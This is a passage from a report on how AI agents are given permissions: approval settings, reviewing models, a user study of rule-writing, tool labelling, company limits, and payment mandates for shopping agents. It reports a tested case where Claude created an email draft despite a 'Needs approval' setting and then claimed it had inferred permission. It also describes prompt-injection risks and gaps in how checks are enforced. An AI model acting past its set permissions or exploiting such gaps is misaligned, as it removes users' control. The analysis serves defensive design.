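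## Rules set in advance by the user, a reviewing model or the company

A standing rule determines in advance whether the software allows a type of action, asks the user first or never carries it out. The traveller in the flight errand might let the agent read the calendar, require it to ask before spending money and forbid it from ever posting in public. The company can also make decisions for the traveller, by having a second model review each action or by setting a limit for all its customers.

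### From a sentence to something software can check

Suppose the traveller writes, "Only give my passport details to airlines." A program can't apply that sentence as it stands. Someone first has to decide whether "passport details" means just the number or also a photo of the page, and whether a travel agency that sells airline tickets counts as an airline. A version that a program could check might read:

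*If a form, message or file contains the passport number, send it only to addresses on this list of airlines. For any other address, ask.*

The program then has to sit between the agent and the websites so that it can stop a call before it goes out. Yan built one for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for finding and calling tools. When the agent connects to a service, the program gets a list of the service's tools and labels each one by what it can do, such as spend or delete. When the agent later calls a tool, the program looks up the user's rules for that label and forwards the call, blocks it or asks the user. The strictest rule applies if several match, and the program asks the user if none do.

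Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for permissions that can differ from user to user. Five offer a menu like the permission screen on a phone, with choices such as "always", "once" and "never". A menu leaves little room for error, but the traveller can set the passport rule only if the developer thought to include it. Six accept rules written in ordinary sentences, and in four of those a model translates the sentences into internal rules. The traveller can write exactly what they want, but the model may misclassify the travel agency as an airline. Another five have a model predict the rules, usually from the request, instead of asking the user for them. Such a system might infer from "move my flight to Friday" that the agent may contact the airline but not the bank.

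Three proposals label data instead of actions. For example, the software marks a traveller's passport number as private and refuses to send private data to any tool marked public. The label normally stays with the data when the agent copies it, so copying the passport number into a file called "itinerary" would not get it past the check. Labelling is the weak point because, as Michael and Roesner found, users of these systems can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. The traveller might therefore have no say in whether a booking site counts as public.

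In 12 of the 21 proposals, an ordinary program or the user checks whether each call complies with the rules. Most of the others use a model to check the call or to write the program that checks it, and text planted in an email or web page could mislead that model.

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that require little work from the user, state rules in a formal notation and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None of the 21 systems they looked at does all three. Writing a precise rule takes work, and if the user doesn't do it, a model usually does. They still think the combination is achievable, because several systems already do two of the three.

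Users may need to change a rule later. If the traveller starts booking through a specialist agency next year, for example, the passport rule will need an exception. But only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals adjust their rules to the user's past answers but give the user no way to reverse the adjustment, so one hasty "yes" could become permanent.

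### Five products in mid-2026, and what has changed since

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They opened new accounts, connected a test Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and gave the agents tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

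| Product | Late May to early June 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Usually asked under "Needs approval", but sometimes let an action through without telling the user | Automated review is becoming the default on most plans, and a stricter "Always ask" setting is arriving |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders, but users could not withdraw that access from an old session | Same choices as Claude, plus a compulsory prompt before permanent deletion of files |
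| ChatGPT chat | Asked before every action that needed permission, with no way to approve in advance | Settings range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions" |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking | Withdrawn and replaced by ChatGPT Work |
| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automated reviewer for all tools or none | Still asks by default, with the reviewer still optional |

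Michael and Roesner concluded that these products tended towards two extremes. Some showed approval requests so often that users would probably stop reading them. The main alternative was a reviewing model that users could barely inspect or control.

In the clearest example, the researchers set Claude's tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft anyway. According to a browser log, the software had marked the call as requiring no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The researchers reproduced the problem at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft harms nobody, so letting it through may have been sensible, but the setting was supposed to leave that decision to the user. Blocking the tool altogether was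 the only sure way to prevent this.

The walkthrough is limited because two researchers cannot see inside closed products, and a model may act differently from one day to the next. They found that agent mode offered no chance to approve or refuse an action, yet OpenAI listed user confirmations for high-impact actions among the product's safeguards. Perhaps OpenAI did not count opening a mailbox as high-impact, although it is for someone whose inbox holds medical letters.

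Anthropic now explains this behaviour openly in *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Claude asks the user in "Manual" mode, uses an automated check in "Auto" mode and does neither in "Skip" mode. In Auto, a tool set to "Needs approval" runs without a prompt unless the check flags the action as risky. The explanation is an improvement, but the setting's name is more misleading than it was in June, because a user who reads "Needs approval" will expect a prompt.

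"Always ask" is closer to what such a user wants. Anthropic writes that Claude "is built to ask" before each use of a tool with this setting, even in Skip mode. But the setting covers one tool at a time, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another. If a traveller chose "Always ask" for the tool that opens emails, the agent could still read much of the same text through the search tool. Clicking "Always allow" in a later chat, for example on a phone, overrides the setting.

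In auto mode, tools that a user has set to "Always allow" skip the automated check, unless the developer of the connection has marked them as destructive. Someone who allowed email sending months ago to stop the prompts may now have less protection than someone who never chose a setting.

ChatGPT has changed more. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that make ChatGPT ask about everything, or let it read, take low-risk actions or take all actions without asking. Sending a message, making a purchase and sharing health or identity information can all count as higher risk. Under the low-risk setting, ChatGPT would therefore probably run the flight errand without interruption until it had to change the booking or text the sister. The general menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", but the setting may be available for individual apps.

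These intermediate settings weaken Michael and Roesner's June account of two extremes. They are still coarse, since they apply to an app, an account or a tool and not to a recipient or an amount. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a request on OpenAI's community forum, shows that some users want narrower rules. The user who posted it had to approve the same routine updates to a project planner every time and asked for rules that cover one action, selected pages or the next 30 minutes. For the traveller, an equivalent rule would allow messages to the sister until Friday evening.

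### Handing the decision to a reviewing model

A reviewing model can let an action run, block it or send it to the user. In Codex, the main agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act freely. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, such as contacting a new website, a separate agent judges the request. OpenAI writes that this reviewer considers the user's intent, the agent's environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

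OpenAI reports that Codex sessions inside the company stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewing model approves around 99% of the requests it sees. When it refuses one, Codex often finds a safer way to continue. Neither this approval rate nor the 97% rate at which Claude Code users accept prompts shows whether the reviews are careful. To find out, a company has to count how many dangerous requests the reviewer stops.

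Unlike a person, a reviewing model doesn't tire after 50 requests. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary and gives no deterministic guarantee of security. If a shopping agent used the same design and the traveller had connected an email account, opening a medical letter would probably not require crossing a boundary, so the reviewer wouldn't check it.

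Standing rules can also exempt actions from review. OpenAI advises programmers to allow precise commands, because a broad rule can let through actions that the reviewer is supposed to check. For example, a rule that let an errand agent send any message would stop the reviewer from checking who receives them.

Claude's Auto mode covers more of the agent's actions. It checks them for signs of prompt injection or of data leaving the user's control, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and returns to requiring the user's approval after repeated blocks. Claude Code also returns to user approval when the automated reviewer is unavailable. Anthropic can turn off automated review from its own servers, and sessions then start in Manual mode.

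This wider check reduces the user's privacy. It saves their attention partly by letting the company look more closely at what the agent does. When Claude uses a browser, the check can include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record. If the traveller has an airline's passenger form open, the screenshot might show a passport number. The check also uses more of the customer's usage allowance.

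Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to consider switching to Manual, when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. Most errands worth delegating involve at least one of these. But Auto is becoming the default on the individual plans, so customers who want Manual have to find the setting and change it. Anyone who doesn't, including customers who have never read the advice, gets the reviewing model instead.

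### An experiment with rules that people write themselves

In August 2026, Yan compared user-written rules with the alternatives among 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions that covered the inbox, a trip to the airport and plans for the rest of the trip. Eleven actions were necessary, such as booking a $35 ride and telling a roommate. The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to:

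- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add $12 travel insurance
- buy a $25 lounge pass
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- read recent bank transactions
- read private messages

One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, a reviewing model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. No option was preselected. Five harmless actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

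| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds |
| Four user-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). With the rules, about 1.4 more of the seven unwanted actions went through per person. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

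The rules did not reliably save time over the single day either, though they might over a longer period. Participants with rules spent about 98 seconds each answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for setting the rules. If a second day went the same way, they would save about 44 seconds compared with people who approve everything, but that would matter little if the rules kept letting more overreach through.

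### Why the rules blocked less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules left the decision for later. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The broad categories explain part of this. "Spend money" covered both the $35 ride the user had requested and a lounge pass no one had requested. "Never" would have blocked the ride, while "allow" would have let the assistant buy the pass. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples from each category, such as paying a necessary fee and buying an optional extra. In 53 of the 66 cases where a participant gave different answers to the two examples, the rule was "ask".

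But people also hesitated when their own answers were consistent. Participants chose the matching rule in only half of the 22 cases where they had answered "never" to both examples or "do it automatically" to both. Every private-information action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they couldn't know what the assistant would try. If they had all chosen "never" for private information, the share of overreach the group blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%, about the same as with automated review.

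The popularity of "ask" can't explain the whole result, because the group asked to approve every action also decided case by case and did much better. The groups differed more in how they answered the prompts. Of the 245 overreach actions that the rules group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run and "ask" rules produced 199 prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, or 67%, while people asked to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreach. If the rules group had refused each type of action as often as the other group did, their design would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, matching the other design with far fewer prompts.

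It is unclear why they approved so much more, and Yan's experiment did not collect their reasons. The approval rate at the prompts may be higher partly because cautious people chose "never", leaving more lenient people to answer. But that can't account for the overall result, which includes the actions that "never" blocked. Seeing fewer prompts is not a good explanation on its own either, since participants with automated review saw slightly fewer still and approved only 46% of the overreach. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that they had already dealt with the danger, or took a prompt as a sign that their rule was working.

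Some participants went against views they had expressed minutes earlier. In 56 cases, a person said beforehand that the assistant should never do something, set the category to "ask" and then got a prompt about that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, but a traveller who rules out letting the assistant read private messages probably doesn't expect to allow it later the same day.

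### What weakens the result

The most obvious concern is that Yan didn't recruit all the participants in the same way. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone because it was too small, bringing it to 35. These later recruits could have differed from the others in ways that made them more lenient. But they didn't create the effect, because the gap between rules and approving everything grew to 25.0 points when Yan repeated the analysis with only the original sample. That estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2 points, because the original rules group had only 16 people.

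Participants received $10 for about 11 minutes and could not lose money or expose a real secret. People would probably guard their own bank transactions more closely. The lack of real stakes affects all three groups, so it casts more doubt on the approval rates than on how the designs ranked.

Automated review, however, had unusually favourable conditions. Yan generated the reviewer's decisions before the experiment, and they happened to send all seven overreach actions to the user. A reviewer in a real product would miss some. If participants answered the remaining prompts the same way, the review group would block as little overreach as the rules group only if the reviewer missed more than a quarter of it. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a reviewer that catches everything, and even then 46% of the overreach went through.

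Yan alone designed the study, decided which actions counted as overreach and analysed the data. Yan registered the main comparisons in advance and released the data and code, so others can check the calculations but not the judgement behind the labels. For example, all 31 people in the rules group who were asked about the call to the airport approved it, and many of them may have considered it good service rather than overreach. But the result doesn't depend on that call, because the rules group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. For reading private messages, the rate was 74%, compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action.

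The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that writing rules makes people careless. It tested four broad rules that participants had never used. A narrower rule, such as one that allows rides under $40 and requires approval for other purchases, might have worked better. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after the user has given the same answer several times, and that the settings page could estimate how many prompts an "ask" rule will produce. Neither idea has been tested yet.

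### When the software misjudges a tool

Yan sorted the 18 actions into categories by hand, so every rule applied to the right actions. A real product has to sort tools from many developers automatically, and a tool's name may not reveal what it does. To test how well a model does this, Yan had three people label 120 tools by their consequences and compared the model's labels with theirs. On the 100 tools not used to refine its instructions, the model got the main consequence right for 90% and the full set of consequences right for 69%.

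Errors matter most when the user has said "never". Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. With the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the model's confidence was low enough to trigger a question for only three of the 120 tools, so most mistakes went through without one.

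The labels were also unstable for difficult tools. Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult and ten clear tools. The model gave half of the difficult tools different action labels across runs, but its labels for the clear tools never changed. A "never" rule could therefore protect a user one day and not another, even if the user changed nothing.

The 14% isn't a forecast for shoppers, because Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, and more tools for programmers than a consumer product would have. Results could also be worse in real use, since Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. Still, the model got the full set of consequences right for 73% of the 120 tools, compared with 43% for a simple keyword search.

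Part of the problem is that Yan's program labels each tool once, before the agent uses it. An airline might offer a single "manage booking" tool that lists Friday's flights for free and also charges the $85. Both calls would carry the same label, so a "never spend" rule that blocked the charge would also stop the traveller from seeing the flights. Checking the details of each call would help, as would a payment service that refuses the charge.

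Commercial products can rely on labels from the developers of connected services, but these are also incomplete. Anthropic tells business customers that most connections organisations build for themselves don't mark their tools as read-only. When an organisation requires approval for changes, Claude Cowork therefore treats all of those tools as able to change something, which leads to more prompts. But if a tool set to "Always allow" lacks a "destructive" mark, it can delete data in Auto mode without a check.

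### Limits the company fixes for everyone

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists tasks that Claude may not do in a web browser even with the user's permission. They include buying things, creating accounts, trading investments, permanently deleting emails or files, and handling sensitive credit card or identity data. Claude also may not follow instructions it finds in emails or on web pages.

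The usefulness of such a list depends on how well it is enforced. Software can recognise a trading website and refuse to open it. A ban on following instructions in emails is harder to enforce, because a message from the user's sister saying "please send me your flight number" is also an instruction in an email. Enforcing that ban depends largely on a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

A second kind of limit blocks whole websites. Anthropic uses a blocklist of high-risk sites in both browsers that Claude can use. OpenAI's blocklist for ChatGPT agent covered connected apps as well as the browser, so the agent couldn't reach a blocked service through an app instead. Blocking by address is easy to enforce but crude, since a site may offer both harmless and dangerous functions.

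Companies can also make confirmation compulsory. Anthropic requires the user's explicit permission whenever Claude enters potentially sensitive information into a website, grants an authorisation or changes permission settings. The rule on settings protects the user's other controls, because an agent that could change its own settings could remove every limit the user had chosen. The guide also says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in Skip mode, so users may be unsure whether it will ask before entering sensitive information into a form.

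A fixed limit on sharing passport numbers can protect users but also block legitimate bookings. Michael and Roesner's airlines-only rule would block a traveller who books through a specialist service. Anthropic's list appears to be stricter, since "ID data" presumably includes passport numbers. If so, Claude in Chrome could find an international flight but not fill in the passenger form, even on the airline's own site.

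That restriction is a small inconvenience for most travellers, since typing the passport number takes perhaps a minute, worth about 33 cents at $20 an hour. If we assume, for illustration, that a leaked number costs its owner $500, the benefit of the ban outweighs that inconvenience when it prevents at least one leak in every 1,500 bookings.

Limits on an agent can be a greater burden for someone who can't easily take over from it. A person with little use of their hands may want an agent because forms are hard to fill in. A ban on identity data would remove much of the agent's value to them, even if the limit is worthwhile on average. Similarly, when a ban on buying makes an agent stop at the checkout, most shoppers need only a few clicks to finish, but others may be unable to complete the purchase.

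Fixed limits also vary between products, even within one company. Anthropic does not let Claude in Chrome permanently delete files, but it lets Claude Cowork do so once the user clicks "Allow". Anthropic also bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, while OpenAI and Meta sell agents that can make them. Customers cannot yet consult a shared standard to learn which tasks an agent will refuse.

### Which limits users can loosen

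| Limit | Can the user loosen it? |
|---|---|
| Purchases, new accounts and identity data in Claude in Chrome | No |
| Sensitive information, downloads and authorisations in Claude in Chrome | Only by approving each case |
| Ordinary actions on a website in Claude in Chrome | Yes, with "Always allow actions on this site" |
| Permanent deletion of files in Claude Cowork | Only by approving each case |
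| ChatGPT app actions that need extra safety review | No lasting approval, and some actions may be refused outright |
| Other ChatGPT app actions | Yes, for many personal accounts |
| Restrictions set by an employer | No |

Employers have more power over these limits than individual customers do. An organisation's owner can let Claude search and summarise email but not send it, and individual members can't override that choice. If several limits cover the same tool, the strictest one applies. In Claude Cowork, members of business plans also can't give lasting approval to tools that change data unless the owner turns that option on, and Anthropic ignores any such approvals they saved earlier.

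The defaults favour organisations too. New tasks on Anthropic's Enterprise plans mostly still start in Manual mode, while individual plans are moving to Auto. A family booking a holiday therefore gets a looser default than a large company, even though only the company has security staff to study the settings. One reason is that customers at home may have less patience for prompts and an employer has more data to lose. But the family is less likely to notice when the reviewer makes a mistake.

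A company could let users loosen the passport limit and still keep most of the protection. It could allow recognised airlines from the start, block everything else and let the traveller add a named booking service on a settings page. The agent should have no access to that page, so that text planted on a website could not cause the agent to add the site to the list. The company would still have to decide how difficult this change should be. Many people will add a site without checking its address if it takes one click in the middle of a booking, but the traveller will type the passport number in by hand if the change takes ten minutes.

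## Spending limits and authority to pay

Anthropic's ban on purchases in Chrome is the simplest spending limit, but it doesn't help someone who wants an agent to shop. If a company lets its agent buy things, the payment passes through a shop, a card network and a bank. Each can refuse the payment, but only using the information it has.

### From an instruction to a payment

Suppose a shopper tells an agent, "Buy me a pair of these jeans, $100 at most." In a full version of the process, the payment goes through five steps:

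1. The shopper gives the instruction, and the agent looks for the jeans.
2. The agent's software turns the instruction into a payment mandate, a recorded, checkable statement of what the agent may buy, for how much and until when. The shopper approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the phone adds a digital signature.
3. The card network or wallet issues a restricted credential. This is a substitute card number that works only within set limits, such as one shop and $100.
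4. The shop checks that it accepts this agent and that the basket matches the mandate, then requests the payment.
5. The shopper's bank approves or declines the charge, based on the amount, the shop, the credential's limits and its usual signs of fraud.

The signature is a code that the phone computes from the text of the mandate and a secret key. If anyone later changes "$100" to "$1,000", the code no longer matches the text. An agent compromised by a prompt injection therefore can't raise its own limit unnoticed. But the signature doesn't help if the software misinterpreted the instruction and the shopper signed the mandate without reading it.

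The bank normally sees the name of the shop and the total but not the contents of the basket. It can decline a $140 charge on a credential with a $100 limit, but it can't tell whether the agent bought one pair of jeans or ten. The shop sees the basket but, without a mandate to compare it with, has little reason to question a large order.

Restricted credentials can also fail at the checkout. Iwanow, in *Agentic Commerce's biggest hurdle is a human problem*, writes that platforms increasingly refuse virtual cards because the cards don't support recurring payments or authorisation holds, or because people use them for fraud. Some rail passengers, for example, disable a virtual card before the operator can collect the fare. Being able to switch off a card protects shoppers from a runaway agent, but dishonest shoppers can use it to leave sellers unpaid.

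### Buying with the user present, and later without them

When the user is present, the agent fills the basket, shows the final price and waits for approval. The mandate can then record one exact purchase, such as a pair of jeans in size 32 for $89 from a named shop. ChatGPT Wallet works roughly this way, since the user must confirm every purchase.

When the user is absent, the mandate has to record the conditions for buying. A shopper might sign a mandate on Monday for "these jeans, if they drop below $50", and the agent might buy them at 3 a.m. on Thursday. Nobody looks at the basket before payment, so nobody can add a condition the shopper left out. Software can easily check a price, but it can't reliably judge whether another pair is "similar".

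This kind of purchase also conflicts with the checks that banks have added over the past decade, such as approval in an app or a code by text message. Iwanow points out that an agent could read the code from the user's phone, but this may breach the bank's terms and would defeat the purpose of the code. A signed mandate is a better substitute because it shows that the shopper personally agreed to the conditions, but it can go out of date. If the shopper buys the jeans in a local shop on Tuesday, the agent still has permission to buy a second pair on Thursday unless the shopper remembers to cancel the mandate.

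*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) mentions two measures that would help here: permissions that expire and an extra confirmation before high-impact transactions. An agent could buy the jeans unattended if the purchase meets the conditions, and otherwise wait for the shopper.

Visa expects people to accept fully autonomous purchases only after purchases that involve a person have worked reliably for them. That fits the surveys, in which people were much less willing to let an agent pay without asking. This expectation also suits Visa's commercial interests, because the company earns money from both kinds of purchase and has the most to lose if early mistakes put people off.

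### Ten pairs of jeans

Iwanow gives an example of a spending limit that fails even though the agent stays within it. A shopper sets a $100 budget for jeans. A shop marks the jeans down by 90%, to $10 a pair, and the agent buys ten pairs.

The agent has stayed within its budget, and the $100 charge from a clothes shop looks ordinary to the bank. Stewart Gloster and colleagues describe such outcomes as "technically correct yet misaligned with user expectations". A good model would usually interpret "a pair" as one pair. The limit matters when the model gets this wrong, or when a banner advertising ten pairs as a bargain leads it to buy them.

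If jeans cost more than $50 a pair, an agent with a $100 budget can buy only one pair, so the budget also limits quantity. At $50 the agent can buy two pairs, at $25 four, and at $10 ten. A shopper who tested the budget on full-price jeans would conclude that it kept the agent to one pair, but it would no longer do so if a sale cut the price to $50 or less.

A complete mandate needs at least seven fields:

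| Field | Entry for the jeans | What could happen without it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | This model, in blue, size 32 | The wrong size or colour | Shop |
| Quantity | One pair | Ten pairs in one order | Shop |
| Unit price | At most $90 | A dearer pair that uses up the allowance for delivery | Shop |
| Total | At most $100, with delivery and tax | A $25 charge for express delivery | Shop and bank |
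| Merchant | The maker's own online shop | An order from a fake shop | Card network and bank |
| Expiry | Midnight on Sunday | A purchase after the shopper has found jeans elsewhere | Card network and bank |
| Repeat orders | None | Ten separate orders for one pair each | Card network and bank |

The last field is needed because the quantity field limits only what each order can contain. If the mandate allows one pair per order and doesn't restrict further orders, the agent can place ten $10 orders, and each will pass. The total must therefore cover all the orders together, like the cumulative cap described earlier.

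The merchant field matters most when the offer is a scam. A fake shop that advertises $10 jeans meets every price limit, and the low price attracts the agent. But an agent that may buy only from the maker can't use a genuine offer elsewhere. A list of several trusted shops would be a reasonable compromise.

Few people will fill in seven fields to buy jeans, but the software can propose most of the entries. It can infer a quantity of one from "a pair" and default to no repeat orders and an expiry after a few days. The shopper then only has to approve one sentence: "One pair, blue, size 32, up to $100 with delivery, from the maker's shop, by Sunday." If the shopper's time is worth $20 an hour, spending ten seconds reading that sentence costs about 5.6 cents. The check is worth the time if it prevents a $90 purchase of unwanted jeans once in 1,600 orders.

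The right settings depend on the purchase. Someone who wants dishwasher tablets every month, for example, has to allow repeat orders, with a limit such as one box every four weeks. Iwanow recommends limiting how often an agent may buy, partly to catch typing errors that multiply an order by a hundred.

### The payment schemes

Shops and banks can check these fields only if they receive them in a form their software can read. Google, Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe have developed schemes for this, and the schemes record different information.

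Google released its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* lists Adyen, Alipay, Amex, Mastercard, PayPal and Worldpay among the contributors. In the original version, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for the exact basket and price. A user who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" with the conditions for a later purchase. Of the four schemes, this one distinguishes most clearly between these two kinds of consent. The card network and the bank also receive a record showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

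Stripe, a payments company, and OpenAI launched their Agentic Commerce Protocol a few weeks later. It began with purchases inside ChatGPT, where the user sees and confirms the basket. Stripe then gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. These limits cover three of the seven fields in the table. The token does not need to state the quantity when the user has just seen "10 pairs" on the screen, but it would offer less protection if the agent were buying while the user slept.

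The first product built on that protocol, Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, has struggled. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* suggests that Instant Checkout "isn't dead forever" and could return as an Amazon buy button. OpenAI's newer payment product is ChatGPT Wallet.

Visa's programme combines substitute card numbers for agents with a way for shops to recognise them. Under its Trusted Agent Protocol from October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it apart from an unknown bot. The signature identifies the agent but does not establish what the user agreed to. Visa has also worked with OpenAI. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, the consultant Richard Crone complains that Visa is equipping the language models before the banks and retailers.

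Mastercard is running pilot payments in several countries through its Agent Pay programme, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*. In one pilot, an agent bought a T-shirt through the live payment system of Santander, a Spanish bank. Trusted Agents' newsletter *The Agentic Shift* reports that Santander and Mastercard called it the first complete payment by an AI agent within a regulated bank framework. The agent worked under "predefined limits and permissions". A single purchase shows that the connection works, but it provides little evidence of how well the limits hold against mistakes or attacks.

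Mastercard has added a record of the user's wishes, described in *Verifiable Intent*. The record uses selective disclosure, so each company receives only the details it needs. A shop could confirm, for example, that an order for jeans fits the mandate without learning what else the shopper has authorised. Companies can also use the record to settle disputes.

A record of consent can count against the shopper as well as for them. If the shopper signed for "jeans, $100 in total", the record proves that the agent was allowed to buy ten pairs within that limit. An incomplete mandate may leave the shopper worse off in a dispute than no mandate at all, so companies have good reason to make the quantity field compulsory.

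Mastercard is also preparing for agents that buy services from each other, and expects these payments to come in "very high volumes, very small values". Nobody can approve each one, and a limit on each payment does little to control total spending, since 10,000 payments of one cent still add up to $100. The user therefore depends almost entirely on the cumulative limit, the list of permitted sellers and the expiry date.

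### What six banks warned about

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a report with principles for shopping agents. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the banks found customers enthusiastic but thought the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers worry that an agent will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and they are unsure whom to turn to if that happens.

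Two of the risks in the banks' report concern the way an agent pays. The agent might ask for the customer's card details and enter them directly into websites. This exposes the card number to every site the agent visits, and text planted on a site could trick the agent into revealing it. A restricted credential largely solves this problem, because a thief can do little with a number that works in only one shop and expires on Sunday. An agent might also steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protections. None of the seven fields in the jeans mandate prevents that, so it would need an eighth field specifying the payment method.

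The banks also have a commercial interest here. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) warns them of a market "where agents, not consumers, choose the financial partner". An agent that moves customers to another payment method may leave them with less protection, but it also takes business from their bank. The warning about card details is sound regardless of this interest, but the warning about steering needs evidence that agents choose methods that are worse for their users, not just less profitable for banks.

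The banks plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers. They want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, to be more open about how agents make decisions and to safeguard customers' data. They also want different systems to work together, and they want consumers and merchants to be free to choose which AI shopping services they use.

Mandates and restricted credentials protect only the payments that go through them. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. An agent signed in as the customer may be able to transfer money directly from the account, without a shop checking the basket against a mandate. The bank then has to work out from activity during the session whether the customer or software is operating the account.

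### Whether a person must approve what agents do in finance

In 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted on draft "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. The draft offers non-binding options, with stricter controls when more is at stake and additional points on human oversight of generative AI and agents.

The industry mainly asked for flexibility. In July, GFMA (2026), a global association of banks and capital market firms, urged the FSB to avoid language that could be read as requiring human oversight in every case. It argued that automated controls, alerts and independent testing may work better for lower-risk and internal uses than manual reviews that add nothing. It also wanted regulators to consider whether oversight is "effective in practice", not just whether a person formally signs off.

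Tests of approval prompts support this last point, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they were supposed to catch. A bank could satisfy a formal rule by having a clerk approve hundreds of agent payments a day and still stop very few bad ones.

But "effective in practice" is meaningful only if someone measures how well oversight works, for example by inserting false payments and counting how many the reviewers stop. GFMA opposes detailed requirements and wants firms to develop their own ways of deciding which uses are important enough for strict controls. A regulator that accepted all of this would have no common measure for comparing banks' oversight. GFMA's case is also stronger for internal tools than for tools that handle customers' savings, and GFMA accepts that uses affecting customers need more scrutiny.

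UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, complained in November that expectations about human involvement in agentic AI were unclear. It noted that several laws address the subject, including the EU's AI Act and data protection law. It also warned that a flaw in one agent can spread errors through others, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible.

The FSB addressed its draft to financial institutions, so the draft is relevant to an agent that a bank runs but much less relevant to Muse or a dot, even when they spend money from the same account. GFMA points out that financial regulators often have no direct authority over the technology companies that supply AI.

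### Which shops let agents in

Even with a valid mandate and the bank's approval, an agent can't buy from a shop that turns it away. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes how widely retailers differ. QVC, the television shopping company, lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the fashion brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own. eBay has banned "buy for me" agents that lack its permission since 20 February 2026, according to Iwanow.

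Shops have commercial reasons for caution. NatWest's *Agentic payments* reports that merchants fear losing their direct relationship with customers, competing on price alone and paying new intermediaries. Iwanow adds that one person's agent may load hundreds or thousands of pages without seeing advertisements, so the shop pays for more traffic and earns less from it. Walmart's approach addresses the first fear because Walmart still deals with the customer at the point of sale.

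Shops that refuse agents may lose sales, though the numbers are still small. At the British retailer John Lewis, AI agents' share of searches rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year. Amazon can refuse agents more easily than most shops, since PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's own website. Smaller shops may be unsure what to do. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at UK online retailers and found that merchants believe agents are already buying on their sites, but far fewer feel they have the standards or guidance to respond.

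### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

The most important legal dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon. Amazon (2025) demanded in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity stop this, and sued a few days later under federal and California laws against computer hacking.

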